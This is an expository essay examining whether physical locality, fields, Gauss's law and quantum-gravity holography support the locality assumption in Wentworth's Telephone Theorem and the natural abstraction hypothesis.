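# Long-range forces, fields and entanglement: does physics support the locality assumption behind natural abstraction?

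## The abstraction argument and where it assumes locality

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that parts of the world have low-dimensional summaries, and that many kinds of mind will converge on the same ones. A low-dimensional summary is a few numbers that carry all the information about a system that matters elsewhere. Gases are the standard example. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, yet an engineer needs only its temperature, its volume and the number of molecules to predict how it will push on a piston. If the hypothesis is right, gears, trees and cats also have summaries of this kind, and a person, an alien and a neural network would use roughly the same ones because the world fixes which details matter at a distance.

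The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the idea in many online posts. One of them, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), divides it into three claims: that the information about a system that is relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system, that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn them. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people want, care about the hypothesis because an AI system that shared human concepts would be much easier to interpret and direct.

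The argument for expecting such summaries depends on distance. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's programme, illustrates this with a cat chasing a mouse. The mouse can ignore the motion of single hairs in the cat's fur, because noise washes out such small effects before they can make any difference to it. The cat's position and direction have steadier effects, so almost any creature in the mouse's place would track both.

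The argument assumes that influence travels step by step through the intervening space and picks up noise along the way. This assumption is not obviously true. Gravity and electric forces act between bodies that are far apart, and light carries readable detail across billions of light-years. Entanglement, a quantum link between systems whose joint state is not a mixture of separate states for each, correlates the outcomes of distant measurements. Physicists have not written about the abstraction argument, and alignment researchers have discussed these objections mostly in short posts and comments, so links between the two literatures are usually inferences found in neither.

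### Variables, graphs and blankets

The argument uses random variables, which are quantities with uncertain values, such as the position of one molecule at one moment. An interaction graph is a network whose nodes are physical variables and whose edges join variables that act on each other directly. The graph is sparse if each node has few edges. A row of dominoes gives a sparse graph because each domino touches only its neighbours, whereas an office where anyone can phone anyone gives a graph with an edge between every pair of people.

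Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, in bits. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when a third variable Z is already known. Suppose two people watch the same fair coin toss and each write down the result. The mutual information between their notes is one bit. Someone who already knows how the coin landed learns nothing more about the second note by reading the first, so the conditional mutual information is zero. The coin toss *screens off* one note from the other, meaning that the notes are independent conditional on its result.

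A region's Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside independent of the outside once their values are known. Wentworth's example is a box that someone closes and later opens. The inside can affect the outside only through the walls or through the state of the box at the moments of closing and opening, so the blanket includes those two states as well as the walls. A snapshot of the walls would not be enough, because things inside and outside might share a cause from before the box was closed.

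### The Telephone Theorem

The central result is in Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words are usually garbled by the end, but the length of the message may survive because each player passes that on fairly reliably. Wentworth proposes treating the whole physical world this way.

Suppose a source, M₀, is surrounded by nested Markov blankets M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each enclosing the one before. If the source is a hot toaster, the blankets might be successive layers of air between it and a thermometer. Because each layer is a blanket, Mₙ₊₁ contains no information about the source beyond what Mₙ contains, so I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) = 0. A sequence with this property is a Markov chain.

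Now consider how much two neighbouring layers jointly reveal about the source. The total is the same in whichever order one counts it:

I(M₀; Mₙ) + I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The second term on the left is zero, so

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0.

Information about the source therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next. This is the data processing inequality. TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* states the general form, that no processing of Y can increase the information Y gives about X. Since the information never increases and cannot be negative, it must approach a limit if it starts out finite, so the loss at each step must shrink towards zero.

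What does a step with no loss look like? If Mₙ reveals nothing about the source beyond what Mₙ₊₁ reveals, then both layers support the same conclusion about it. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for that conclusion, meaning the full probability distribution over M₀ that someone who knew Mₙ ought to hold. Then

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls such an equation, in which some feature of one layer always equals some feature of the next, a deterministic constraint. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves that, for variables with finitely many values, a step loses no information about the source if and only if such a constraint holds and the equal features contain all the information the layers have about the source. For the limit, Chan, Lang and Jenner prove that fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some random variable. According to Wentworth, information is lost unless the later layers conserve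 it almost perfectly.

The theorem looks most convincing for a box of gas. The layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are the same in every snapshot, so each gives a constraint of the right form, and physicists already use these variables to describe a gas. Chaos wipes out other information about the molecules, because a tiny error in one molecule's position changes the angle of its next collision and so its later path, and the error keeps multiplying. An error that doubles with each collision is about a billion times larger after thirty collisions.

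Classical mechanics is deterministic and reversible, so the exact state of an isolated gas fixes its exact state at any earlier time, and no information is lost however chaotic the motion. Chaos erases information only when there is some uncertainty to amplify. Wentworth takes that uncertainty from quantum mechanics, but disturbances from the container walls or an observer's limited precision would also be enough. The erasure therefore depends on noise as well as dynamics, and it is relative to a level of precision that no realistic observer can exceed.

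Chaos also disrupted Wentworth's research plan. He had hoped to compute abstractions by approximating a system piece by piece with linear equations. His project update reports that this failed because a small region of the space of possible states does not reveal which information chaos will destroy. So even if forces act only between neighbours, one has to follow whole trajectories, which wander far away and come back, to find out which information survives.

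Noise at every step does not always destroy all the information, because redundant copying can carry some of it through indefinitely. In Wentworth's counterexample, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, each with a small independent error of standard deviation σ, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. No string ever matches its parent exactly, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, because the independent errors average out over more strings. In the limit, a whole generation gives as much information about the original length as one measurement with error σ. The constraint therefore need not hold exactly at any finite layer.

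### Where the argument needs locality

Nothing so far is physics. The theorem holds for any Markov chain, whether its links are layers of air or rumours in a village. Physics enters when Wentworth explains why there should be many layers between distant things at all. Information that travels far, he writes, passes through many intermediate messages, and he adds in brackets: ["This has to be the case, because the physics of our universe is local."]

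He does not argue for the sentence, though much depends on it. Chan, Lang and Jenner give locality, noise and chaos as the mechanisms that keep most information from spreading in their list of the programme's main claims. In their account, locality provides the layers, noise makes each layer lossy, and chaos causes the information to be lost within few layers.

Without the first of these, a single edge could run from the toaster straight to a thermometer in the next town. Every blanket around the toaster would then have to include whatever that edge carries. The message would pass through one round of noise instead of many, and the distance would make no difference. In the extreme case, every variable acts directly on every other, as in a literal reading of Newton's law of gravity. No set of variables in between would then separate two regions, so there would be no nested blankets for the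 theorem to work on.

### A chain with numbers

In a simple model, each variable in a row is a noisy copy of the one before. It equals the previous variable times 0.9, plus enough Gaussian noise to keep the variance constant. Neighbours have correlation 0.9, and correlations multiply along the chain, so variables n steps apart have correlation 0.9ⁿ. The mutual information between two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation r is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. The table compares this chain with one whose correlation is 0.99 per step.

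| Steps from the start | Bits about the start, 0.9 per step | Bits about the start, 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.00002 | 0.33 |
| 500 | less than 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00003 |

In the first chain, the information is nearly gone after ten steps. The second chain takes about ten times as long to lose it. In both, the information falls to zero in the limit. The theorem's constraint is then trivial, because observing a distant enough variable does not change what one believes about the start. The theorem does not distinguish the two chains, although an observer fifty steps away would find them very different.

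One of the main published objections, from Chan, Lang and Jenner, is that the theorem concerns infinite distance, while the abstractions people care about apply at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise, and by the heat death of the universe it is certainly irrelevant. If only information that survives to infinity counted as an abstraction, the gear's speed would not be one.

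Information theorists have results about the rate at which information is lost, but the rate depends on the channel. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) surveys bounds on how much information a given noisy step must destroy, and works out how to combine them across a network. *Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels* (2015) explains that, for Gaussian noise, limiting the signal's average power does not guarantee that a fixed share of the information, measured by the standard divergence between distributions, disappears at each step. Roughly, the signal can include rare, very large values that the noise barely disturbs. The regular decay in the table depends on both the signal and the noise being Gaussian.

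### How much the theorem proves

A commenter on Wentworth's post gives a harsher assessment, which they call an "uncharitable summary". It reduces the theorem to two statements. The first is that the distribution over M₀ implied by Mₙ is enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ, which the commenter calls tautological. The second is that this distribution stops changing in the long run, which amounts to saying that one cannot keep losing information forever.

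This seems about right as a description of the mathematics. The function fₙ is defined as whatever the layer reveals about the source, so it must capture all of that information. Wentworth's defence would be that the theorem helps researchers decide where to look. They can search for quantities that stay equal from layer to layer by solving equations, which is much easier than computing probability distributions over huge numbers of variables. In statistical mechanics, the same search finds energy and particle number. That is a good reason to use the theorem as a guide, but a weaker reason to treat it as evidence that the world has simple summaries.

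The same commenter notices that the theorem and abstraction run in opposite directions. The theorem fixes one thing to predict and takes evidence from farther and farther away. An abstraction of a toaster should instead summarize one nearby object in a way that helps predict many distant ones. The theorem does not establish that a single small summary is enough to predict all of them.

The most serious gap is that the theorem does not imply low-dimensional summaries. In the appendix to their review, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that readers often assume it does, and that Wentworth himself has sometimes cited it for this claim. The theorem also holds for a chain in which all the information survives to any distance, and the "summary" is then as large as the source. The reviewers agree with Wentworth that the universe has good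 small summaries at large distances. They think the support for this comes from examples and experience, and they would rather settle the remaining doubts with experiments than with theorems.

They also raise the problem that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, since either position reveals something about the other. But the pair can also be described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and those two variables may share no information. Physicists use both descriptions. Locality would help here as well, because it gives a reason to divide the world into small patches of space rather than into more exotic combinations.

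### Four meanings of "local"

Much of the difficulty in judging the argument comes from the word "local", which can stand for at least four claims.

- *Dynamical locality*: direct influence runs only between neighbours in space and time.
- *Screening off*: for two separated regions there is a set of variables in between that makes them independent once it is known.
- *Correlation decay*: the statistical dependence between two regions falls with the distance between them, at some rate.
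- *Low-dimensional summary*: a few numbers about a region carry everything that matters elsewhere.

The hypothesis depends on the last of these. Wentworth asserts the first in his bracketed sentence, but the others don't necessarily follow from it.

Dynamical locality and screening off do not guarantee a small summary. A counterexample is a row of memory cells, each holding a million bits, in which every cell copies its left-hand neighbour perfectly at each tick of a clock. Influence runs only between neighbours, so the row has dynamical locality. Each cell also screens off the cells on its left from those on its right. But all million bits reach the far end, and the smallest complete summary of the first cell is a million bits long. Screening off guarantees only that the blanket itself is a sufficient summary, and blankets can be big. In a cubic grid with a thousand sites along each edge,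 the surface contains about six million sites, which is far fewer than the billion in the whole cube but still far more than a few numbers.

Correlation decay does not guarantee a low-dimensional summary either. Suppose there are a million independent copies of the noisy Gaussian chain from the table, each with correlation 0.9 per step. Every correlation fades exponentially with distance. After ten steps, the chains together still carry about 94,000 bits about their starting values, spread evenly, so an observer who drops half of the chains loses half of the information. After fifty steps, only about 19 bits remain, still spread over a million separate numbers. Decay limits how much information arrives but does not concentrate it in a few variables. This example also has dynamical locality and screening off, so even the three properties together do not guarantee a low-dimensional summary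 at any finite distance where there is still information to summarise.

The example does produce a small summary if three of the million chains have correlation 0.9999 per step and the rest stay at 0.9. After a hundred steps, the three slow chains together carry about 8.5 bits about the start, while all the others together carry about 0.0005. A distant observer can therefore get practically all the remaining information about the start from three numbers. The summary is small because the chains lose information at uneven rates, and a handful of quantities outlast the rest by a wide margin.

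Later work on the hypothesis tries to derive small summaries in other ways. The Lightcone Theorem, for example, starts from the finite speed of influence. Another approach uses natural latents, which are hidden variables that explain the dependence among observed ones whether or not the interaction graph is sparse. In the box of gas, the conservation of energy and molecule number plays the same role as the three slow chains. These conservation laws do not follow from the rule that influence runs only between neighbours.

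## The view that physics is local enough

Wentworth gives a fuller version of his claim about local physics in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. His theorems apply to worlds with local dynamics, and he thinks ours is one because it has a light-speed limit and things interact directly only with what is near them in spacetime. They can affect anything farther away only through influences that propagate.

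Wentworth models the world as one causal graph whose edges follow the structure of spacetime. He imagines a small four-dimensional sphere around a chosen event, then a larger one around that, and so on. Each sphere is a Markov blanket. The blankets could also be other surfaces, or something more abstract. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that this gives no unit of distance, since one can pack the spheres closely or loosely. Wentworth agreed, and said the blankets are meant to define "far away".

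Filan also asked about a house with two directional antennas that beam out different signals. Wentworth replied that one can draw the blankets along either beam, and that different information survives in each direction. He described the signal as present throughout the cone of air along the beam, so he seems to count the electromagnetic field among his variables already.

Physicists more often describe a system by its total state and a rule for the next state than by a causal network. In reply to a commenter, Wentworth said he prefers to start from causal networks because the equations of physics are generally local in both space and time, and a network can represent both. The definition of a dynamical system doesn't specify which parts of the state are near each other. He thinks scientists work this way too, by taking a small region and looking for mediating variables that make its behaviour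 reproducible whatever happens elsewhere. Those variables are a Markov blanket.

Turning a local equation into a network is mechanical. Take a wave on a row of sites, and choose the clock tick so that the wave moves one site per tick. The standard wave equation then becomes

u(i, t+1) = u(i−1, t) + u(i+1, t) − u(i, t−1) + s(i, t),

where u is the height of the wave and s is any source at that site. Each value depends on the two neighbours and the local source one tick earlier, and on the same site two ticks earlier. If someone shakes site 0, site 50 stays exactly as it would have been for the next 49 ticks.

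### From action at a distance to fields

Newton's law of gravity looks like a counterexample to locality. Every body attracts every other, and the force between two bodies at any moment depends on their positions at that same moment. The force weakens with distance but never reaches zero.

Newton's critics also disliked action at a distance. Followers of Descartes held that matter cannot act where it is not, and that bodies move one another only by collision. Kochiras (2013) recounts in *Causal Language and the Structure of Force in Newton's System* that Newton argued the heavens are nearly empty, because any medium dense enough to push the planets along would eventually stop them. His critics took him to mean that bodies attract each other across a void. Newton told the theologian Richard Bentley that ["the cause of gravity is what I do not pretend to know"]. Scholars still disagree about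 whether he accepted action at a distance, and Kochiras thinks he considered it without ever endorsing it.

Fields removed the difficulty because a field has a value at every point of space, and a charged particle responds only to the value where it is. According to Albert and Galchen, in *Nonlocality from Newton to Maxwell*, physicists first treated fields as bookkeeping and came to think of them as real for two main reasons. First, energy and momentum balanced only once Maxwell assigned some of each to the field as well as to the particles. Second, Maxwell's equations had solutions without any charges, in which electric and magnetic fields drive each other through space at the speed of light. Moving a charge changes its field nearby first, and the change spreads outward in a spherical shell at the same speed.

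Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an instrument three metres from the charge registers nothing for ten nanoseconds. The delay is a little over eight minutes at the Sun's distance. Gravity has the same delay in general relativity, Einstein's replacement for Newton's theory. Albert and Galchen say that this account doubles the basic kinds of things in the world by adding fields to bodies. They also argue that quantum entanglement brings back the problem of nonlocality, but that objection is separate from the one based on long-range forces.

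### Gauss's law

One of Maxwell's equations still looks nonlocal. Gauss's law relates the charge Q inside any closed surface to the electric field E on that surface:

∮ E · dS = Q/ε₀.

The left side is the flux, the total field passing outwards through the surface, and ε₀ is a constant of nature. The law holds at every moment, even for a sphere a light-year across. How can the flux through such a sphere always match the charge at its centre if the charge's influence takes months to reach the surface?

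It can because net charge is conserved. Moving a charge around inside the sphere leaves the total charge unchanged, so the total flux stays the same, and the pattern of flux over the surface changes only when the shell arrives. The total changes only when charge crosses the surface, so the cause of the change is at the surface itself. For a very small surface the law becomes div E = ρ/ε₀, which relates the field around a point to the charge density ρ at that point.

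In *Local Simulation Algorithms for Coulombic Interactions*, Levrel, Alet and colleagues illustrate this on a grid. They put one unit of charge on a site with four links and send a flux of ¼ out along each. Then they move the charge to the site on its right. To satisfy Gauss's law again at that step, only the flux on the link between the two sites has to change, from ¼ to −¾. The old site now has three outward fluxes of ¼ and one of −¾, which add up to zero, and the outward fluxes at the new site add up to one.

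Gauss's law also fits the Telephone Theorem, although the connection seems to be absent from both literatures. If a charge sits inside nested surfaces with no charge between them, the total flux is the same through every surface, which is a deterministic constraint in Wentworth's sense. This leaves open how much else can be learned about a source from its static field.

### Three sites

Delays explain how the influence of moving charges is consistent with locality. A field that has settled down is more puzzling, because its values at distant points can be correlated at a single moment. Those correlations don't imply direct connections, as a very small example shows.

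Imagine three beads in a row between two walls. Springs join each bead to its neighbours and the outer beads to the walls. The beads move only up and down, with heights x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the energy is

½[x₁² + (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + x₃²].

In suitable units, the probability of a set of heights is proportional to e raised to minus this energy. Multiplying out the squares turns the energy into ½xᵀKx, where x is the list of heights and K is the matrix of direct couplings. The inverse of K contains the variances and covariances of the heights.

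| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Couplings, K** | | | |
| Site 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Site 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Site 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Covariances, K⁻¹** | | | |
| Site 1 | ¾ | ½ | ¼ |
| Site 2 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Site 3 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ |

The zeros in the corners of K mean that no spring joins the end beads, but their covariance is still ¼. Since each has variance ¾, their correlation is ⅓ and their mutual information is about 0.085 bits.

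Now suppose someone measures the middle bead. The remaining covariance between the ends is ¼ − (½ × ½)/1 = 0, so the middle bead screens off one end from the other. This follows from the general rule that two Gaussian variables are independent given all the others when their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is zero (Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky, 2010, *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*).

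The two ends have a covariance of ¼ even though no spring joins them, and a random walk shows where that number comes from. In *Lecture notes on the Gaussian Free Field*, Werner and Powell (2020) study the same model on larger grids, which they compare to a trampoline made of springs. They prove that the covariance between two sites equals the expected number of times a random walker starting at one visits the other before leaving the grid. In the row of three, the walker steps left or right with probability ½ and stops at a wall. If it starts at one end, the probability that it is at the other end is ¼ after two steps, ⅛ after four, 1/16 after six, and so on. These add up to ½, which the units used here halve to ¼. Any two sites can covary in this way, because a walker that only steps between neighbours can still get from one to the other.

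The contrast is starker for longer rows. For a thousand sites, K has a million entries, of which only 2,998 are nonzero, while every entry of its inverse is positive, as the textbook chapter *Applied Linear Algebra* notes. Lindgren, Bolin and Rue (2021), in *The SPDE approach for Gaussian and non-Gaussian fields*, associate the sparse matrix with how a model is generated and the dense one with the properties that result. Local interaction routinely produces long-range correlations, so they are weak evidence against it.

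But a local coupling matrix does not determine how fast correlations fade. Werner and Powell's formula implies that the sites a quarter and three quarters of the way along a row have correlation ⅓, however long the row is. In the earlier chain with correlation 0.9 per step, correlations fade exponentially. Yet the two coupling matrices are almost identical. Away from the ends, and with the noise scaled to one, the earlier chain's matrix has 1.81 on the diagonal and −0.9 beside it, while a spring model with the same −0.9 would have 1.80 on the diagonal.

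### Leaving the field out

The same matrix explains why electric forces look like action at a distance. Put charges q₁, q₂ and q₃ on the three sites, and replace the springs with links that carry electric flux. At each site the flux out minus the flux in must equal the charge, which is Gauss's law in suitable units. The energy is half the sum of the squared fluxes. Each rule concerns only one site or one link. For given charges, the lowest possible energy is

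½qᵀK⁻¹q = ⅜q₁² + ½q₂² + ⅜q₃² + ½q₁q₂ + ½q₂q₃ + ¼q₁q₃.

The last term is an interaction between the end charges, which share no link. In a warm system, the flux fluctuates around its lowest-energy pattern, but the energy these fluctuations add does not depend on the charges. Summing over every flux pattern therefore multiplies all the probabilities by the same constant, and the formula above still holds. Levrel and colleagues do this calculation in three dimensions and get Coulomb's law, with an energy proportional to qᵢqⱼ/r for every pair of charges a distance r apart.

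So the interaction graph is sparse if its variables include the field. If they include only the charges, an edge connects every pair, and these edges stand for the omitted field.

Maggs and Rossetto tested this in *Local Simulation Algorithms for Coulomb Interactions*. They simulated 36 charged particles in a grid of six sites each way and let only neighbouring variables affect each other. The correlations between charges agreed well with those from a second simulation that solved for the exact electrostatic energy at every step. The field in the local simulation diffused, roughly as heat does, instead of travelling as a wave at the speed of light, yet the equilibrium statistics were still correct. *Local Molecular Dynamics with Coulombic Interactions* points out that the statistical form of Coulomb's law holds even while the field keeps moving, although textbooks usually present the law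 as what remains after the field has settled. Equilibrium correlations are therefore a poor guide to how influence travels, or how fast.

Maggs and Rossetto also warn that coupling each charge to a field like the bead heights, without imposing Gauss's law, gives the energy the wrong sign, so that like charges attract. That sign would be right for Newtonian gravity, where the same sum over a local field makes every pair of masses attract.

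The same effect occurs in statistics when a variable is unobserved. If one ignores the middle bead, the coupling matrix for the two end beads has rows (3/2, −½) and (−½, 3/2), so the end beads now have a direct coupling of −½ where they had none before. *Latent Gaussian and Hüsler–Reiss Graphical Models with Golazo Penalty* (2024) gives an extreme case, in which many observed variables depend on one hidden variable and have no edges among themselves. Leaving out the hidden variable puts an edge between every pair of observed variables.

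Adding one variable fixes that case. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that when there are few hidden variables, the extra couplings form a matrix of low rank, meaning that a few patterns account for all of them. But a field has a value for every site or link, and the matrix K⁻¹ that couples the charges has full rank, so making the whole graph sparse again generally seems to take about as many new variables as there are places for a charge to be.

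### The price in variables

A single bead is enough to separate the left of a row from the right, but in three dimensions a blanket has to enclose the region completely. *Extremes of the two-dimensional Gaussian free field with scale-dependent variance* (2015) states that, in the spring model, the field inside a neighbourhood is independent of the field outside given the values on the boundary. Leaving a single site out of the boundary generally breaks this independence, because the random walker can still get through the gap.

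*Gaussian free field and Liouville quantum gravity* (2024) gives a more precise version. The field inside a region is the sum of two independent parts. One is a random field that is zero at the boundary and independent of the field outside. The other is harmonic, meaning its value at each site is the average of its neighbours' values, and the boundary values determine it completely. The field outside therefore provides information about the field inside only through the harmonic part. But the boundary can have any pattern of values, so in principle the harmonic part can vary in as many independent ways as there are boundary sites.

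Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid roughly quadruples the number of sites on a surface, and a continuous surface has infinitely many points. Even a list of values at all those points is an idealisation, because Werner and Powell explain that in two or more dimensions the continuous version of the spring model has no well-defined height at a single point, only averages over small regions. If the field changes over time, the blanket must also include the field's history on the surface and its initial state inside, like the walls and opening snapshot of Wentworth's box.

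This is not a problem for Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, which sets no limit on the size of a blanket, but it fits less well with the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries. Suppose an astronomer models the Sun and eight planets with Newton's law. The graph has an edge for each of the 36 pairs of bodies, so it is as dense as possible. Yet once the astronomer knows the masses, 54 numbers predict the orbits very well, with three for the position and three for the velocity of each body. Adding the gravitational field makes the model local but requires a value at every point between the planets, so the dense graph is by far the smaller description.

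## The view that fundamental physics is not local in the required way

Wentworth said that the equations of physics are generally local in space and time. A commenter replied that the most fundamental ones are not, and that the useful equations are local only because people can do so little with nonlocal ones. The commenter gave no examples, and Maxwell's equations look like a counterexample, since they relate each point only to its immediate surroundings. But physicists have reasons to doubt that separate regions have fully separate states, and these reasons are much stronger for gravity than for electromagnetism.

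### Constraints within a single instant

Gauss's law limits which fields can exist at a single moment, whereas most equations in physics describe change over time. The limit applies even to the first moment of a simulation, so nobody can choose the initial field in one region independently of the field in neighboring regions.

Suppose a ring has four links joined at four sites. Each link carries a flux of 0 or 1 around the ring, and no site holds any charge. There are 16 ways to assign the fluxes, but Gauss's law requires the flux into each site to equal the flux out, so only all 0 and all 1 are allowed. If we cut the ring into two halves, each with two links, each half has two allowed patterns on its own. These give four combinations, but two of them violate Gauss's law where the halves meet.

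In quantum mechanics, two independent systems with m and n basic states have mn basic states together. The ring has only two basic states, where this rule would give four. Its state space is a sum of pieces, one for each value of the flux across the cut, and one can choose the states of the two halves independently only within a piece. The same is true of electromagnetism, except that each piece is labelled by a pattern of flux over a whole surface instead of one number. Physicists therefore say that the state space of a gauge theory, meaning a theory with this kind of constraint, does not factorise into regions.

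This only slightly weakens the abstraction argument. If the two patterns on the ring are equally likely, the halves share one bit of mutual information, but conditioning on the flux across the cut reduces this to zero, and a blanket can include that flux. The dynamics also remain local, because each constraint involves only the links at one site, and Maxwell's equations preserve the constraints once they hold. Because the arrows in Wentworth's causal network run only from earlier to later, it would need some extra edges between neighbours at the initial moment, but it would still be sparse.

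### The split property

In quantum field theory, the *split property* expresses more carefully the idea that regions have contents of their own. It holds if, for any state of a ball and any state of the region beyond a thin collar around it, some state of the whole matches the first inside the ball and the second beyond the collar. Bahiru, Belin, Papadodimas and colleagues (2023), in *Holography and Localization of Information in Quantum Gravity*, explain that field theories with reasonable thermodynamic behaviour have this property, and that the mutual information between the ball and the region beyond the collar can then be exactly zero. This thermodynamic condition limits how fast the number of states grows with energy. According to *Entanglement, Observers and Cosmology* (2023), the split property probably fails in theories where the number of states grows so fast that there is a maximum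 temperature.

The collar is necessary because ending all correlation at a sharp boundary would take infinite energy. It also lets gauge theories have the split property despite Gauss's law. A charge in the ball would normally change the flux outside, but an opposite charge in the collar can cancel the change. *Holography from the Wheeler-DeWitt equation* (2021) constructs such states for quantum electromagnetism. They differ only inside a region, so no measurement outside it can distinguish them.

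The split property concerns which states are possible. It does not imply that distant regions are uncorrelated in the states that actually occur, so it is weaker than correlation decay. But screening off seems to need something like the split property, because a blanket can hardly separate the inside from the outside if the inside has no variables of its own.

### How gravity could reveal the interior

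Gravity has its own version of Gauss's law. Astronomers can weigh a star from the orbit of a planet, and in general relativity the distortion of space over a very large sphere gives the total energy inside. Unlike charge, the total energy cannot be negative, so nothing in the collar can cancel it. Zero energy also identifies the vacuum, the state with no particles, because no other kind of state has zero energy, whereas infinitely many states have zero charge.

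Energy also governs change over time in quantum mechanics. Physicists represent each measurable quantity by an operator, and they can multiply and add operators to make new ones. If H is the total energy and a is a field at the boundary of space now, the same field a time t later is

a(t) = e^(iHt) a e^(−iHt),

in units where Planck's constant is 2π. Chen, Penington and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic algebras at null infinity*, use this to explain the surprising part of the argument. In a theory with gravity, everything on the right-hand side is available at the boundary now. An observer there could in principle measure today what would otherwise arrive later.

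The physicist Suvrat Raju and several co-authors have developed this into a claim about where information is. In *The Holographic Nature of Null Infinity*, Laddha, Prabhu and colleagues (2020) consider a spacetime that becomes flat far from all matter, where light that escapes ends up at a boundary called future null infinity. They argue that the earliest part of this boundary, before any of the radiation arrives, already contains all information about massless particles such as photons. The argument has three steps, if we leave out some complications about flat space having many vacua.

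1. The total energy is measurable at the early boundary, so whether the system is in the vacuum |0⟩ is measurable there too. The operator for this question is |0⟩⟨0|.
2. Field operators from the early boundary, acting on the vacuum, can produce any state as closely as one likes. Suppose some state had zero overlap with everything they produce. Because energy has a lower limit, the overlap is an analytic function of time, which means that its values over a short interval determine it everywhere. It would then be zero at all times, but operators from all times together do generate every state.
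3. Any measurable quantity is therefore a sum of terms Xₙ|0⟩⟨0|Xₘ†, where Xₙ and Xₘ belong to the early boundary. Each factor is available there, so the whole sum is as well.

The first step needs gravity, but the second also works without it because the vacuum contains so much entanglement. The argument also needs quantum mechanics. Laddha and colleagues illustrate this with two expanding shells of light that have the same mass but reach null infinity at different times. In classical physics, the field ahead of both shells is the same, so a distant observer learns only the mass until a shell arrives. The quantum argument relies on correlations between the energy and other fields, and these correlations have no classical counterpart.

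Raju and his co-authors conclude that the split property fails in quantum gravity. *Holography of Information in AdS/CFT* (2022) points out that if it does fail, physicists have no guarantee that laboratories in separate regions work independently.

Chen and colleagues (2026) make the claim more precise. They find that the energy at a sharply defined moment on null infinity has infinite fluctuations, so they average it over a short time on a large but finite sphere. Each moment then encodes everything too far away for light to connect it with that moment, but not the radiation that has already passed. Over time, information leaks out along with energy. The 2020 result leaves out particles with mass, but *Observing Massive Scattering from Null Infinity* (Melton, Michaelsen and Ruzziconi, 2026) shows that very low-energy gravitons carry information about collisions between these particles to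 null infinity at late times.

Of the four senses of locality, screening off is most at risk here. If the outside fixes the inside exactly, a Markov blanket could make them independent only if it also fixed the inside, so it would need to contain all the information about the inside that it was supposed to separate from the outside. This is probably the best case for the commenter's claim, although neither the commenter nor the physicists connect it to Markov blankets.

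### What a measurement would take

Chowdhury, Papadoulaki and Raju (2021), in *A physical protocol for observers near the boundary to obtain bulk information*, describe how observers could extract the information. They work in anti-de Sitter space (AdS), a curved spacetime that acts somewhat like a box with reflecting walls. Many physicists think quantum gravity in AdS is exactly equivalent to a gravity-free theory on its boundary, a conjecture known as AdS/CFT. If so, the boundary theory must describe everything inside.

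Suppose the observers near the boundary have many copies of an unknown state |g⟩ that has no overlap with the vacuum. They want to know whether it is the state |X⟩ = X|0⟩, where X is an operator they control. They nudge each copy with e^(iJX), where J is a small number, and then measure its energy. To lowest order, the fraction of copies with zero energy is

J²|⟨g|X⟩|².

This gives the overlap between the two states. By repeating the procedure with enough different operators, the observers can identify any low-energy state completely. Without gravity, they would learn nothing about the centre.

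The observers must measure energy finely enough to tell the vacuum from the lowest excited state. They also need many identical copies of the system, which nobody can prepare for something like a cat. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that someone who explored the interior directly would need copies too, because one measurement cannot reveal a whole quantum state. *The Fate of Information Localizability and Holography in Quantum Gravity* (Geng, Jafferis and colleagues, 2025) adds that determining the full state takes exponentially many measurements. A general state of 50 two-level systems takes about 10³⁰ numbers to specify.

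Gravity is also extremely weak. If the energy in a sealed box changes by one electronvolt, roughly the energy scale of a chemical reaction between two molecules, the box's pull on an object a metre away changes by about 10⁻⁴⁶ metres per second squared. An object that had been accelerating at that rate since the Big Bang would have moved about 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the width of an atom. Measuring this change would reveal only the box's total energy, whereas the protocol depends on much subtler quantum correlations. Laddha and colleagues themselves say that opening a sealed box of qubits is the only practical way to read it.

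The effect is not always small, however. Geng and colleagues consider a task that requires less than determining the full state. They find that observers at the boundary of empty AdS could use a modest number of simple measurements to detect a particle before any signal from it arrived. The precision is limited because a more precise measurement causes a larger shift between time at the boundary and time in the interior. If the shift is too large, the particle reaches the boundary before the measurement ends. In ordinary field theory, strong quantum correlations between two distant regions limit how strongly either can be correlated with a third. In *A Toy Model of the Information Paradox in Empty Space*, Raju (2019) calculates that gravity in AdS can break this limit by a factor of order one.

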